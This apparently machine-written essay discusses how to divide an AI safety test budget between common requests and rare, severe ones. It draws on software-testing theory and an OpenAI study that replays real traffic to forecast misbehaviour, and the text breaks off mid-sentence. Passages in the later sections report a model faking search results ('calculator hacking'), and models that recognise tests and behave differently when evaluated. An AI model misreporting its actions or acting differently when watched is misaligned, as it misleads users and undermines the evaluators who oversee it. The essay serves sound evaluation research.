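# Testing rare, high-severity cases more heavily than their share of traffic in AI safety evaluation

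## How dividing tests by traffic hides rare, severe failures

Before releasing an AI assistant or a new version of one, developers run it on a set of test cases and grade what it does. A test case is usually a message, sometimes a whole conversation or a task, with a standard that the response has to meet. Writing or collecting each case costs money, as does having a person or another model grade the result, so developers have to divide a limited budget among the kinds of request the assistant will receive.

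Dividing tests by traffic is a natural way to start, and it works for common requests. But it leaves almost no tests for requests that are both rare and dangerous, such as a message from someone who is thinking of suicide, or a request to unlock an account that may belong to somebody else. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, advises them to mirror the real-world distribution of tasks and to factor in edge cases.

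A *slice* is a defined subset of the requests a system receives, which survey statisticians call a "stratum". *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for subsets whose members are related in meaning, and points out that a model with high average accuracy can still do badly on some of them. A slice's *traffic share* is the fraction of requests to the live service that fall in it. *Proportional allocation* gives each slice a share of the test cases equal to its traffic share, and *over-sampling* gives a slice more than that.

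A *failure* is a response or action that falls below the standard for its case. The failure rates testers report depend on where they set that standard. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives its results under three nested definitions of failure: harmful outputs only, harmful outputs plus failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. *Severity* is how bad a failure is for the people it affects, including whether anyone can undo the damage. An awkward sentence and a wrong dose are both failures, but the wrong dose is far more severe.

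### An invented assistant with 10,000 test cases

In this invented example, a company runs an assistant for its account holders and has a budget of 10,000 test cases. It sorts requests into five slices, with each request in exactly one slice. The last column of the table gives the chance that testers see at least one failure in a slice if the assistant fails 2% of the requests there.

| Slice | Traffic share | Cases under proportional allocation | Chance of seeing a failure at a 2% failure rate |
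|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 96% | 9,600 | almost 100% |
| Billing | 3% | 300 | 99.8% |
| Medication questions | 0.85% | 85 | 82% |
| Account recovery | 0.10% | 10 | 18% |
| Crisis language | 0.05% | 5 | 9.6% |

A typical everyday failure is a clumsy summary. A billing failure might be a wrong fee, which the company can refund. A single failure in the bottom three rows can mean a harmful dose, a stolen account or a missed chance to direct someone to help. Those three rows together receive 100 of the 10,000 cases.

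Real traffic is also concentrated in a few topics. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about a million messages and found that three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) account for nearly 80% of conversations. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

### Too few cases to see the failure

Suppose the assistant mishandles 2% of crisis messages. All five crisis cases then pass with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the testers see a failure only 9.6% of the time.

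A far worse assistant can also pass. An assistant that fails 40% of the time will still pass all five cases about 8% of the time, and about one time in three it will fail no more than one. A single failure is also hard to interpret, because the lowest nonzero failure rate that five cases can show is 20%. On the rare occasions when the assistant with the 2% failure rate fails a case, its measured rate is therefore at least ten times its true rate.

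These figures assume that the testers include exactly five crisis cases. If they instead draw 10,000 requests at random, about one sample in eight will contain two or fewer. The figures also treat the cases as independent, but five rewordings of the same message provide less information than five different messages.

A bigger test can catch rarer failures, but it will still tend to miss the rarest. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model for which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get it to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will most likely include none of these, but ten billion prompts from users will include roughly a hundred.

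Responses can be rare as well as messages, because a language model may answer the same message differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases in which a "safe" model rarely produced harmful outputs but would still produce them at the scale of deployment. Running each of the five crisis cases a thousand times would help detect such outputs, but it would not test the kinds of crisis message that are missing from the five.

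### An average that barely moves

Now suppose a new version of the assistant gets much worse at crisis messages, and its failure rate there rises from 2% to 40%. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all slices, of traffic share times failure rate, so it changes by

0.0005 × (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.00019,

or 0.019 percentage points.

To see how small that is, suppose the old version fails 2% of the time in every slice. Over the 10,000 cases, the old version fails about 200 times and the new version about 202, while chance alone shifts the total by around 14 from one set of cases to the next. If the failure rate on everyday requests also fell from 2% to 1.98%, the two changes would cancel, and the company would report an unchanged failure rate even though the new version mishandles two in five crisis messages.

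A larger test alone does not fix this. A test a hundred times as large would contain 500 crisis cases, enough to reveal a 40% failure rate to anyone who looked at them separately, but the overall rate would still move by only 0.019 points. Reporting results for crisis language separately, without enlarging the test, avoids the averaging but leaves the testers with only five cases.

The averaging problem is an old one in machine learning. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 Google checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues, warns that a model's overall accuracy can improve by 1% while its accuracy for one country drops by 50%. In medical imaging, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that broad labels such as "lung cancer" had grouped together. More recently,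 MIT's LIDS laboratory described chest X-ray models that improved at diagnosis overall but got worse for patients with pleural conditions. These systems classify images, but averaging works the same way for language models. Yet public leaderboards for language models rarely break down their scores, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

A release rule that pools all the cases inherits the weakness. One of the sample criteria in Anthropic's guide is that a content filter should flag less than 0.1% of outputs in 10,000 trials as toxic. If the invented company adopted the same limit for failures of every kind, it would tolerate up to nine. All five crisis cases could fail, along with four others, and the assistant would pass. (The guide is not blind to severity: another of its sample criteria wants 90% of errors to be merely inconvenient rather than egregious.)

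The overall rate also counts a clumsy summary and a missed suicide threat as one failure each. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding how language-model systems should route and escalate requests, argues that a deployment metric has to reflect how serious failures are as well as how often they occur. Testers can do this by giving each slice a severity weight, a number for how bad one failure there is relative to an ordinary failure. But weights do not make up for missing cases, because if testers see no crisis failures, the crisis weight is multiplied by zero.

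### A small share of a large number

The number of failures people encounter is the number of requests multiplied by the failure rate, so a category with 0.05% of traffic, a negligible share for most purposes, can still produce many failures when volume is high. If the invented assistant receives a million requests a day, 500 of them contain crisis language. It mishandles ten of those a day at a 2% failure rate and 200 at a 40% failure rate.

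OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent and that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Chatterji and colleagues reported that 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Together, these figures imply about nine million such messages and one million such users a week. The estimates were made a few months apart, so these totals are rough. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users across all its products, so the volume has probably grown.

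### What the test is for

Whether five crisis cases are too few depends on what the company wants to learn. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises evaluators to decide first why they are running an evaluation, because the purpose affects everything from the choice of benchmark to how they score and report results. The guidance is mainly about capability tests, but this advice matters at least as much for safety tests, where people often use one set of cases for several purposes.

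Software engineers have long separated two of these jobs. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) uses Frankl and colleagues' names for them: *debug testing* looks for as many bugs as possible, however rarely users would meet them, while *operational testing* concentrates on the bugs that users meet most. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws a similar distinction for language models and compares it to learning to drive, where an instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres and an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the learner may drive. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also write that safety evaluations before release have two intertwined goals: stress-testing the model in situations that real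 traffic hardly ever contains, and learning which misbehaviours will occur in use and how often.

For dividing a budget among slices it helps to split the examiner's job in two, which makes three purposes in all.

**Finding failures.** To find failures they can study and fix, testers build a *challenge set*, a collection of cases chosen because they are hard or dangerous, regardless of their share of traffic. If the assistant fails 60 of 300 crisis cases, the company has 60 failures to investigate, but it can't conclude that 20% of real crisis messages go wrong. The number of faults found is also a poor guide to how often failures occur, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In Zhao's example from old IBM software, removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every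 five years prevents 0.2.

Estimating how often failures occur in use calls for a *representative sample*, which is a set of cases drawn at random from production traffic, or for an allocation that imitates one. Proportional allocation works well for this. With 10,000 cases and a true overall failure rate of 2%, the estimate will usually be within about 0.3 percentage points of that rate. Having only five crisis cases is not a problem here, because they hardly affect the overall rate.

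A *failure ceiling* is the highest failure rate in a slice at which the company allows release. Breck and colleagues suggest rules of this type, such as requiring error on a given slice to be under 5%. Zhao offers a stricter rule for a customer-support model, under which testers accept a version for billing disputes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below a hypothetical threshold of 2.5%. In a small slice, a low observed rate meets the first rule even if it rests on five cases, while the second requires enough cases to make a high true rate implausible.

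Five passes out of five are equally weak evidence whether the slice is half of all traffic or a two-thousandth of it, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases the testers ran in the slice and how they chose them. Proportional allocation sets the number of cases by traffic share, which has almost no bearing on how many the slice needs.

So the same split of 9,600, 300, 85, 10 and 5 cases can work well for one purpose but be useless for another. The company could raise crisis language from 5 cases to 300, as many as billing has, by taking 295 from everyday requests. This would shrink the everyday slice by about 3% and, at a 2% failure rate, raise the chance of seeing at least one crisis failure from 9.6% to 99.8%. Zhao notes that a single round of testing can serve several purposes if the testers plan the sampling for it and correct the overall estimate for how the mix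 of cases in the test differs from real traffic.

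## The case for testing in proportion to use

Some defenders of proportional allocation know that it gives rare cases few tests. They work in software reliability engineering, the study of how often programs fail in use, and they use the method to guide the search for faults as well as to measure the overall failure rate accurately. They argue that a team never has time to find every fault, so it should look first where users spend their time, because a fault that users rarely meet does little harm.

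### Musa's operational profile

John Musa, an engineer who taught courses on software reliability, organised testing around an *operational profile*, which lists all of a system's operations and the probability of each. An operation is a major task, such as processing a fax call. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Laurie Williams, 2014), a set of slides for Musa's course, explains how to draw up a profile. The team lists everyone and everything that can start an operation, then the operations themselves, and experts check the list. The team then works out how often each operation occurs, preferably from the logs of an earlier release, and divides by the total to get its probability. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations, and each takes about half an hour of staff time to profile. Testers then distribute new test cases in proportion to the probabilities.

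The invented assistant's traffic shares are a crude operational profile with five entries. A company that already runs an assistant can build such a profile from its logs, much as OpenAI uses real traffic to simulate a deployment. Building one for a new product is harder. Chen, Tse and Yu point out in *Proportional sampling strategy* (2001) that usage data often do not exist before launch, that usage can change greatly afterwards, and that different users may use the same software differently.

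Williams's slides give an example of why the profile matters. A system has two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%. Each has ten faults, and the team has ten hours to find and fix them, at one fault per hour. If it spends five hours on each operation, five faults remain in each, and weighting them by use gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Users meet far fewer faults after the second split, although ten faults remain either way.

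The table adds two more extreme splits and a last column in which a failure in B does 20 times as much harm as one in A.

| Hours on A / B | Faults left in A / B | Weighted by use | Weighted by use and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 9 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 1.8 | 18.9 |
| 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| 0 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Even when all failures are equally severe, ignoring B is better than the proportional split. The example supports giving priority to common operations, but not the 9-to-1 split specifically.

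The last column reverses the order. If a failure in B does *c* times as much harm as one in A, the even split leaves 4.5 + 0.5*c* and the 9-to-1 split leaves 0.9 + 0.9*c*. The two are equal at *c* = 9, and above that the even split is better. Nine is the ratio of the two probabilities. Moving an hour of testing from A to B removes a fault in B but leaves one in A that users meet nine times as often, so the move is justified only if a failure in B is more than nine times as harmful.

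In the invented assistant, everyday requests make up 96% of traffic and crisis language 0.05%, a ratio of 1,920 to 1. By the same reasoning, an hour of testing on crisis language is worth more than an hour on everyday requests only if a crisis failure is more than 1,920 times as bad. A missed suicide threat may well be that much worse than a clumsy summary, but a company can't assume a large enough difference for every rare slice it wants to over-sample.

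The hurdle is probably lower in practice, because the example assumes that every hour fixes one fault wherever the team spends it. After thousands of everyday cases, another hour of testing them will tend to find fewer faults, while a slice with five cases may still have faults that are easy to find. Musa also allowed for severity to some extent, advising testers to run every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and non-critical.

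### The proportional sampling theorem

In 1994 T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu proved a theorem that seems to favour proportional allocation. It compares two ways of choosing *n* test inputs. In *random testing*, testers draw all *n* at random from everything the program can receive. In *partition testing*, they first divide the inputs into slices and then draw a chosen number from each. If each slice's number of tests is proportional to its size, partition testing is never less likely than random testing to reveal at least one failure, wherever the failures lie.

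The conditions Chen and colleagues set are that the slices do not overlap, both methods use the same total number of tests, and testers draw inputs independently and with replacement, giving every input in a slice an equal chance. Each slice's proportional number of tests must also be a whole number, so in practice testers usually have to round.

The proof is short. Take two slices with shares p₁ and p₂ of the inputs and failure rates f₁ and f₂, so that the overall failure rate is f = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂. Random testing misses every failure with probability

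(1 − f)ⁿ.

Proportional allocation runs p₁n tests in one slice and p₂n in the other, so it misses every failure with probability

[(1 − f₁)^p₁ × (1 − f₂)^p₂]ⁿ.

The expression in square brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the two pass rates, and 1 − f is their weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so proportional allocation is never more likely to miss than the other method. The two methods are equally likely to miss only if both slices have the same failure rate. The same argument holds for any number of slices.

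Chen and colleagues measure a slice's size by the number of possible inputs in it, because they want to detect any fault, however rarely users would encounter it. The same algebra holds when p₁ and p₂ are traffic shares and testers sample real traffic within each slice, which is the version that applies to an AI assistant.

Chen and Yu later proved the converse, that no other allocation gives this guarantee for every program. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to metamorphic testing, which looks for faults by checking whether a program's answers to related inputs are consistent.

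Suppose testers have ten tests for two slices, one with 90% of the inputs and the other with 10%. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Where the failures are | Random | Proportional (9 and 1) | Even (5 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large slice only, 10% of its inputs | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Small slice only, 50% of its inputs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Proportional allocation matches or beats random testing in both rows, as the theorem requires. The even split does worse than random testing in the first row and far better in the second. Testers who thought the two situations equally likely would do better with the even split, because its average chance of success is 0.69, against 0.56 for the proportional one. Proportional allocation is the safe choice, but not necessarily the best one. Chen and colleagues say they never called it optimal, and they recommend it on the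 premise that testers have no information about which inputs cause failures.

Testers can do better if they know which slices fail more often. In *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, Chan, Chen and Tse (1997) restate a more general result of Chen and Yu's, that an allocation is also at least as good as random testing if it samples no slice more intensively than one with a higher failure rate. Testers need only the ranking of the failure rates, which Chan and colleagues suggest estimating from a program's history of failures or from the complexity of each function. If earlier versions of an assistant failed more often on crisis messages than on anything else, its testers can over-sample those messages and still expect to do no worse than random testing.

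### What the guarantee is worth with 10,000 cases

The theorem concerns the chance of finding at least one failure of any kind. A tester running ten tests on a conventional program has reason to protect that chance, but with 10,000 tests of a language model it is usually close to 100% anyway. If the invented assistant fails on 2% of everyday requests, proportional allocation will produce about 190 everyday failures, and giving each of the five slices 2,000 cases would still produce about 40. Both allocations are practically certain to find a failure, so the theorem gives the company no reason to prefer one to the other.

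Suppose instead that the assistant fails only on crisis messages, at a rate of 2%. Random testing then has a 9.5% chance of revealing a failure. Proportional allocation still does better, as guaranteed, but it raises the chance only to 9.6%. Testing 2,000 crisis cases would raise it to almost 100%.

Like the overall failure rate, these probabilities don't account for severity. Chen and colleagues state that they have no preference for detecting one fault over another. This suits their question, but it means the theorem can't settle how to divide a safety test in which some failures are much worse than others.

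### Whether dividing the inputs helps at all

The theorem contributed to an older argument about how to choose software tests. In 1984 Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos published simulations in which dividing inputs into sensible classes and testing each class barely beat drawing inputs at random. Software testers had long assumed that testing by class must be better. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found the result so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulations with many variations. In the case Duran and Ntafos had examined, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 tests spread over 25 classes.

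In one series of simulations, Hamlet and Taylor did widen the gap by making the classes with high failure rates less likely to come up in random testing. When failure rates and frequency of use were unrelated, one test per class found a failure 68% of the time, against 58% for random testing. With a strong link between high failure rates and rare use, the figures were 71% and 48%. They concluded that dividing the inputs helps only when it puts extra tests where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on suspect code, such as code that has failed before or that the least experienced programmer wrote.

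Hamlet and Taylor, however, held that only a large number of tests that mimic daily use can justify confidence that a program will work in daily use. A tester needs about 4.6 million consecutive passes on inputs drawn from actual use to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs. One test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs.

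Hamlet and Taylor often criticize partition testing in their paper, but they make a firm exception for catastrophic failures. They write that these failures deserve extra effort and that partition testing is "the only way to attack them", because they may be so rare that they are first discovered in use, when it is too late. Their simulations, however, count every failure equally.

*On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) also summarised the early studies as showing no significant advantage for partition testing. However, *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) disputed some of the negative conclusions and defended the method's usefulness.

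Ntafos also criticized the proportional version. In a 1998 paper, he objected that it makes a stronger method behave like a weaker one. In his simulations it usually beat random testing only slightly, and going from 100 tests to 4,000 raised its chance of finding a failure only from 93% to 99.95%, which he thought too small a gain for 3,900 more tests. Chen and colleagues reply that a probability already near 1 can't rise much, and that in safety-critical systems the difference may be a matter of life and death. They also point out that the method puts at least one test in every slice, which random testing does not. Their reply is fair, but one test is very little protection for a slice where a failure could be fatal.

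### Judging a test by the program it leaves behind

Finding failures helps users only if someone fixes them, and some fixes help far more than others. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, therefore judged testing methods by how often the program would fail after the testers had fixed everything they found. They compared operational testing, which follows expected use, with debug testing, which does not.

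The strongest argument for testing in proportion to use, or operational testing, is that its chance of finding each fault matches how often users would run into it, so fixes go where they reduce failures most. Debug testers risk finding fault after fault while barely improving the program, as in Zhao's IBM example. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare."

In one of their examples, a program has a large fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 runs and 19 small ones that each cause a failure once in 10,000. The debug testers are good at finding the large fault but almost never find the small ones. After 400 tests, debug testing has a slightly lower expected failure rate, 0.226% against 0.250% for operational testing. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the rate has fallen to 0.07% with operational testing but remains at 0.19% with debug testing.

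Debug testing can do worse than operational testing even when the testers are skilled. In another example, a program has one large fault and five small ones, each in its own slice, and the testers have six tests. In each of the five small-fault slices, half of the inputs the debug testers choose cause a failure, which would take remarkable skill. They still have only a 4% chance of reaching the target failure rate, against 6% for operational testing. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Pizza and Strigini (1998) extended the analysis to programs that start with different faults, and judged the arguments for operational testing to be stronger than earlier studies had suggested.

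Frankl and colleagues favour debug testing over operational testing when testers have good intuitions about which inputs fail and which of those failures matter most in use. When the remaining failures are extremely rare, only debug testing has some chance of finding them, although it can't show how reliable the program has become.

Over-sampling a slice for its severity relies on a different judgement from the one they distrust. The company needs to know only that a failure on crisis messages would be very bad, which is much easier to judge before testing starts than whether its assistant often fails on them.

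### The assumption of equal costs

In a footnote, Frankl and colleagues explain that they measure a bug's importance only by its contribution to unreliability, not by the consequences of failure. They add that the results could apply separately to classes of failure with particular levels of severity. For the invented assistant, that would mean comparing crisis failures only with each other, and clumsy summaries only with each other. The argument for testing in proportion to use then still mostly holds among crisis messages. If failures there are about equally harmful, testers should concentrate on the kinds of crisis message that people send most often. But the argument is no longer a basis for deciding what share of the tests should be crisis messages.

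Ntafos himself had already worked on that question. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, added the cost of errors to a standard reliability model. Their measure was an upper confidence bound on cost-weighted performance, in effect the worst expected cost that the test results can't rule out. According to Chen and colleagues, they showed that when testers see no failures, the best number of tests for a slice is proportional to its probability of use multiplied by the cost of a failure there. (Gutjahr took up failure costs again in 1995, in a method for estimating them as precisely as possible.)

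The rule's rationale is roughly that, in the worst case after a run of passes, all the undetected failures lie in the slice with the fewest tests relative to its probability times the severity of its failures. Dividing the tests in proportion to that product leaves every slice equally exposed.

If two slices make up 90% and 10% of use, and a failure in the smaller slice is nine times as severe, then use times severity is the same for both and the rule divides the tests evenly. In Musa's example, the even split also overtook the 9-to-1 split at a severity ratio of nine. If all failures are equally severe, severity drops out and the rule becomes proportional allocation.

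## What a large sample of real traffic finds and misses

The support for testing in proportion to use comes mostly from proofs and from simulations of conventional programs. For language models, the best evidence comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They tested whether a large random sample of ChatGPT conversations could predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, and compared the sample's forecasts with those from a challenge set.

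### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, *deployment simulation*, starts with recent conversations between users and the current model, stripped of identifying details. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random, keep each conversation up to the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions, labels each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

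The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study tracks 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine are mostly misleading behaviours, such as inventing a tool's output. These nine refine a list from an earlier post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (2025).

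The sample leaves out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files. The evaluation also tests only one new reply per conversation, although using several replies did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release. It later revised them after making the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

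### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared their forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, which covers nine of the content categories. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The table shows how often each test correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall from one model to the next, in the nine categories that both tests cover.

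| Change in the rate after release | Replayed traffic | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replayed traffic was nearly always right about the larger changes, while the challenge set did about as well as chance. Neither was much use for the smaller changes.

The forecast rates were usually close as well. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, replayed traffic gave a closer estimate than the challenge set in six of nine categories. The statistical evidence for that advantage is thin (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmed, because they corrected errors in the inputs after seeing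 the outcomes.

The forecasts did not do better overall than assuming no change. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on the study's average score. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. The researchers emphasise the large changes, which a company most needs to know about. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed.

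The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. Most of the error came from differences between the test setup and the live service. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

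Calculator hacking is also the best example of how a traffic sample can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI had no test for it, and an automated search through replayed conversations would have found it before release. Testers can only write a challenge set for failures they have already imagined or seen. But this is one example of a fairly common failure, so we can learn little from it about how well the search would find rare ones.

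### A challenge set stuck at zero

One content category, extremism, covers praise, propaganda, recruitment and assistance for extremist causes. The table compares the two tests with what happened after release.

| Model | Failures on the challenge set | Forecast from replayed traffic, per 100,000 turns | Rate in use, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | none | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
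| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The challenge set gave four clean results in a row while the failure rate in use rose, fell and then rose more than fivefold. A likely reason is that the set was made up of prompts that earlier models had failed. Once every new model handles those prompts, the set's results don't show failures on other prompts. OpenAI lists this kind of saturation among the weaknesses of targeted tests.

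The extremism example is better evidence against the challenge set than for replayed traffic. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly all three times, but it gave the same forecast, 1.3 per 100,000 turns, for three models whose real rates ranged from 0.8 to 4.6. That forecast is based on only two or three turns in a sample of 200,000. Extremism accounts for three of the challenge set's six wrong predictions on large changes, because the researchers count an unchanged score as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is right on 9 of 10 large changes and the challenge set on 7 of 10, a much smaller gap.

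The challenge set did better on self-harm, where it showed the right direction of change but greatly overstated the improvement for users. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on its self-harm prompts fell from 4.7% to 1.3%, while harmful self-harm replies in real use fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 turns.

For the company with the invented assistant, this means that finding no failures in 300 crisis cases is weak evidence if they are the same 300 as last year, so it has to keep adding new ones. A random sample would not solve the problem on its budget, because even at GPT-5.4's rate of 4.6 per 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain an extremism failure less than half the time.

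### Tests that models recognise

Language models can often tell when someone is testing them (*evaluation awareness*) and may behave differently as a result. To measure this awareness, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from replayed traffic. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone will oversee or grade it. Metagaming appeared in 0.8% to 76% of the conventional test runs, depending on the test, but in about 0.1% of real and replayed conversations.

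The conventional tests in this comparison included a maths competition, coding benchmarks and invented scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. The model recognised them largely by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Challenging Prompts was not one of these tests, and OpenAI says that many of its targeted tests avoid the problem by using production traffic. Real messages, then, make a test hard to recognise, and the number of cases in each slice has little effect. The invented company should therefore keep most of this advantage while over-sampling if it takes its 300 crisis cases from its own logs, but it may lose the advantage if it writes them from scratch.

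A model can behave worse in a test than in real use, as well as better. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use.

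How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly inferred the aim, but in 23% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, in which ignoring the text would be the right answer. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, a company that sees its assistant fail an invented crisis case should read the response, and the reasoning if it can, before concluding that the assistant would respond the same way to real users.

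Models can recognize replayed traffic as a test too, particularly when they use tools. The invented assistant can't be allowed to unlock real accounts during a test, so a replayed account-recovery request needs a simulated account system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a setting is artificial.

Realistic simulation is possible but takes work. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, and a second model tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses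 and read-only network services.

The figures for GPT-5.2 may also overstate how well the method works today. OpenAI notes that newer models may easily recognise test settings that looked realistic to older ones. Anthropic, which now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts, has said that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

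### A public substitute for private logs

OpenAI has kept using the method. It replayed conversations from GPT-5.4 before releasing GPT-5.5, and its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.6 has a section on forecasting changes in disallowed content this way. But outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a public substitute for private production data. WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access in exchange for agreeing to publication. The researchers drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random, had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the resulting rates with private production data.

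WildChat, a set of old public conversations, worked better than one might expect. In the main study, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, against 1.75-fold with recent private traffic. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But Sheahan and Carroll found that covering 95% of the forecasts requires a margin of about 11-fold in either direction. In the six categories most closely related to tool use and long tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

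They don't report how well WildChat covers people in crisis, but they point out that chats people volunteered for publication may not represent more sensitive uses. An outside evaluator interested in crisis messages or account recovery would therefore have to find cases elsewhere.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts, as many cases as the invented company can afford, to compare 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

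One possible explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that carries over to dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious one, that common failures such as hallucination (stating invented facts) may account for much of Petri's overall score. They aren't sure which is right. If the second is right, even a test made up entirely of high-stakes scenarios can hide severe failures in its average score, and over-sampling dangerous requests won't help much unless testers also separate severe failures from ordinary ones.

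### Failures too rare for the sample

Before looking at the GPT-5.4 outcomes, Williams and colleagues calculated the threshold frequency above which they could be confident of finding a new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They allowed at most a 5% chance of missing one or more kinds above the threshold, or 0.5% for each of the ten.

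An event that appears 20 times on average will appear fewer than ten times with a probability of about 0.5%. With about 700,000 turns, the threshold is therefore

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%,

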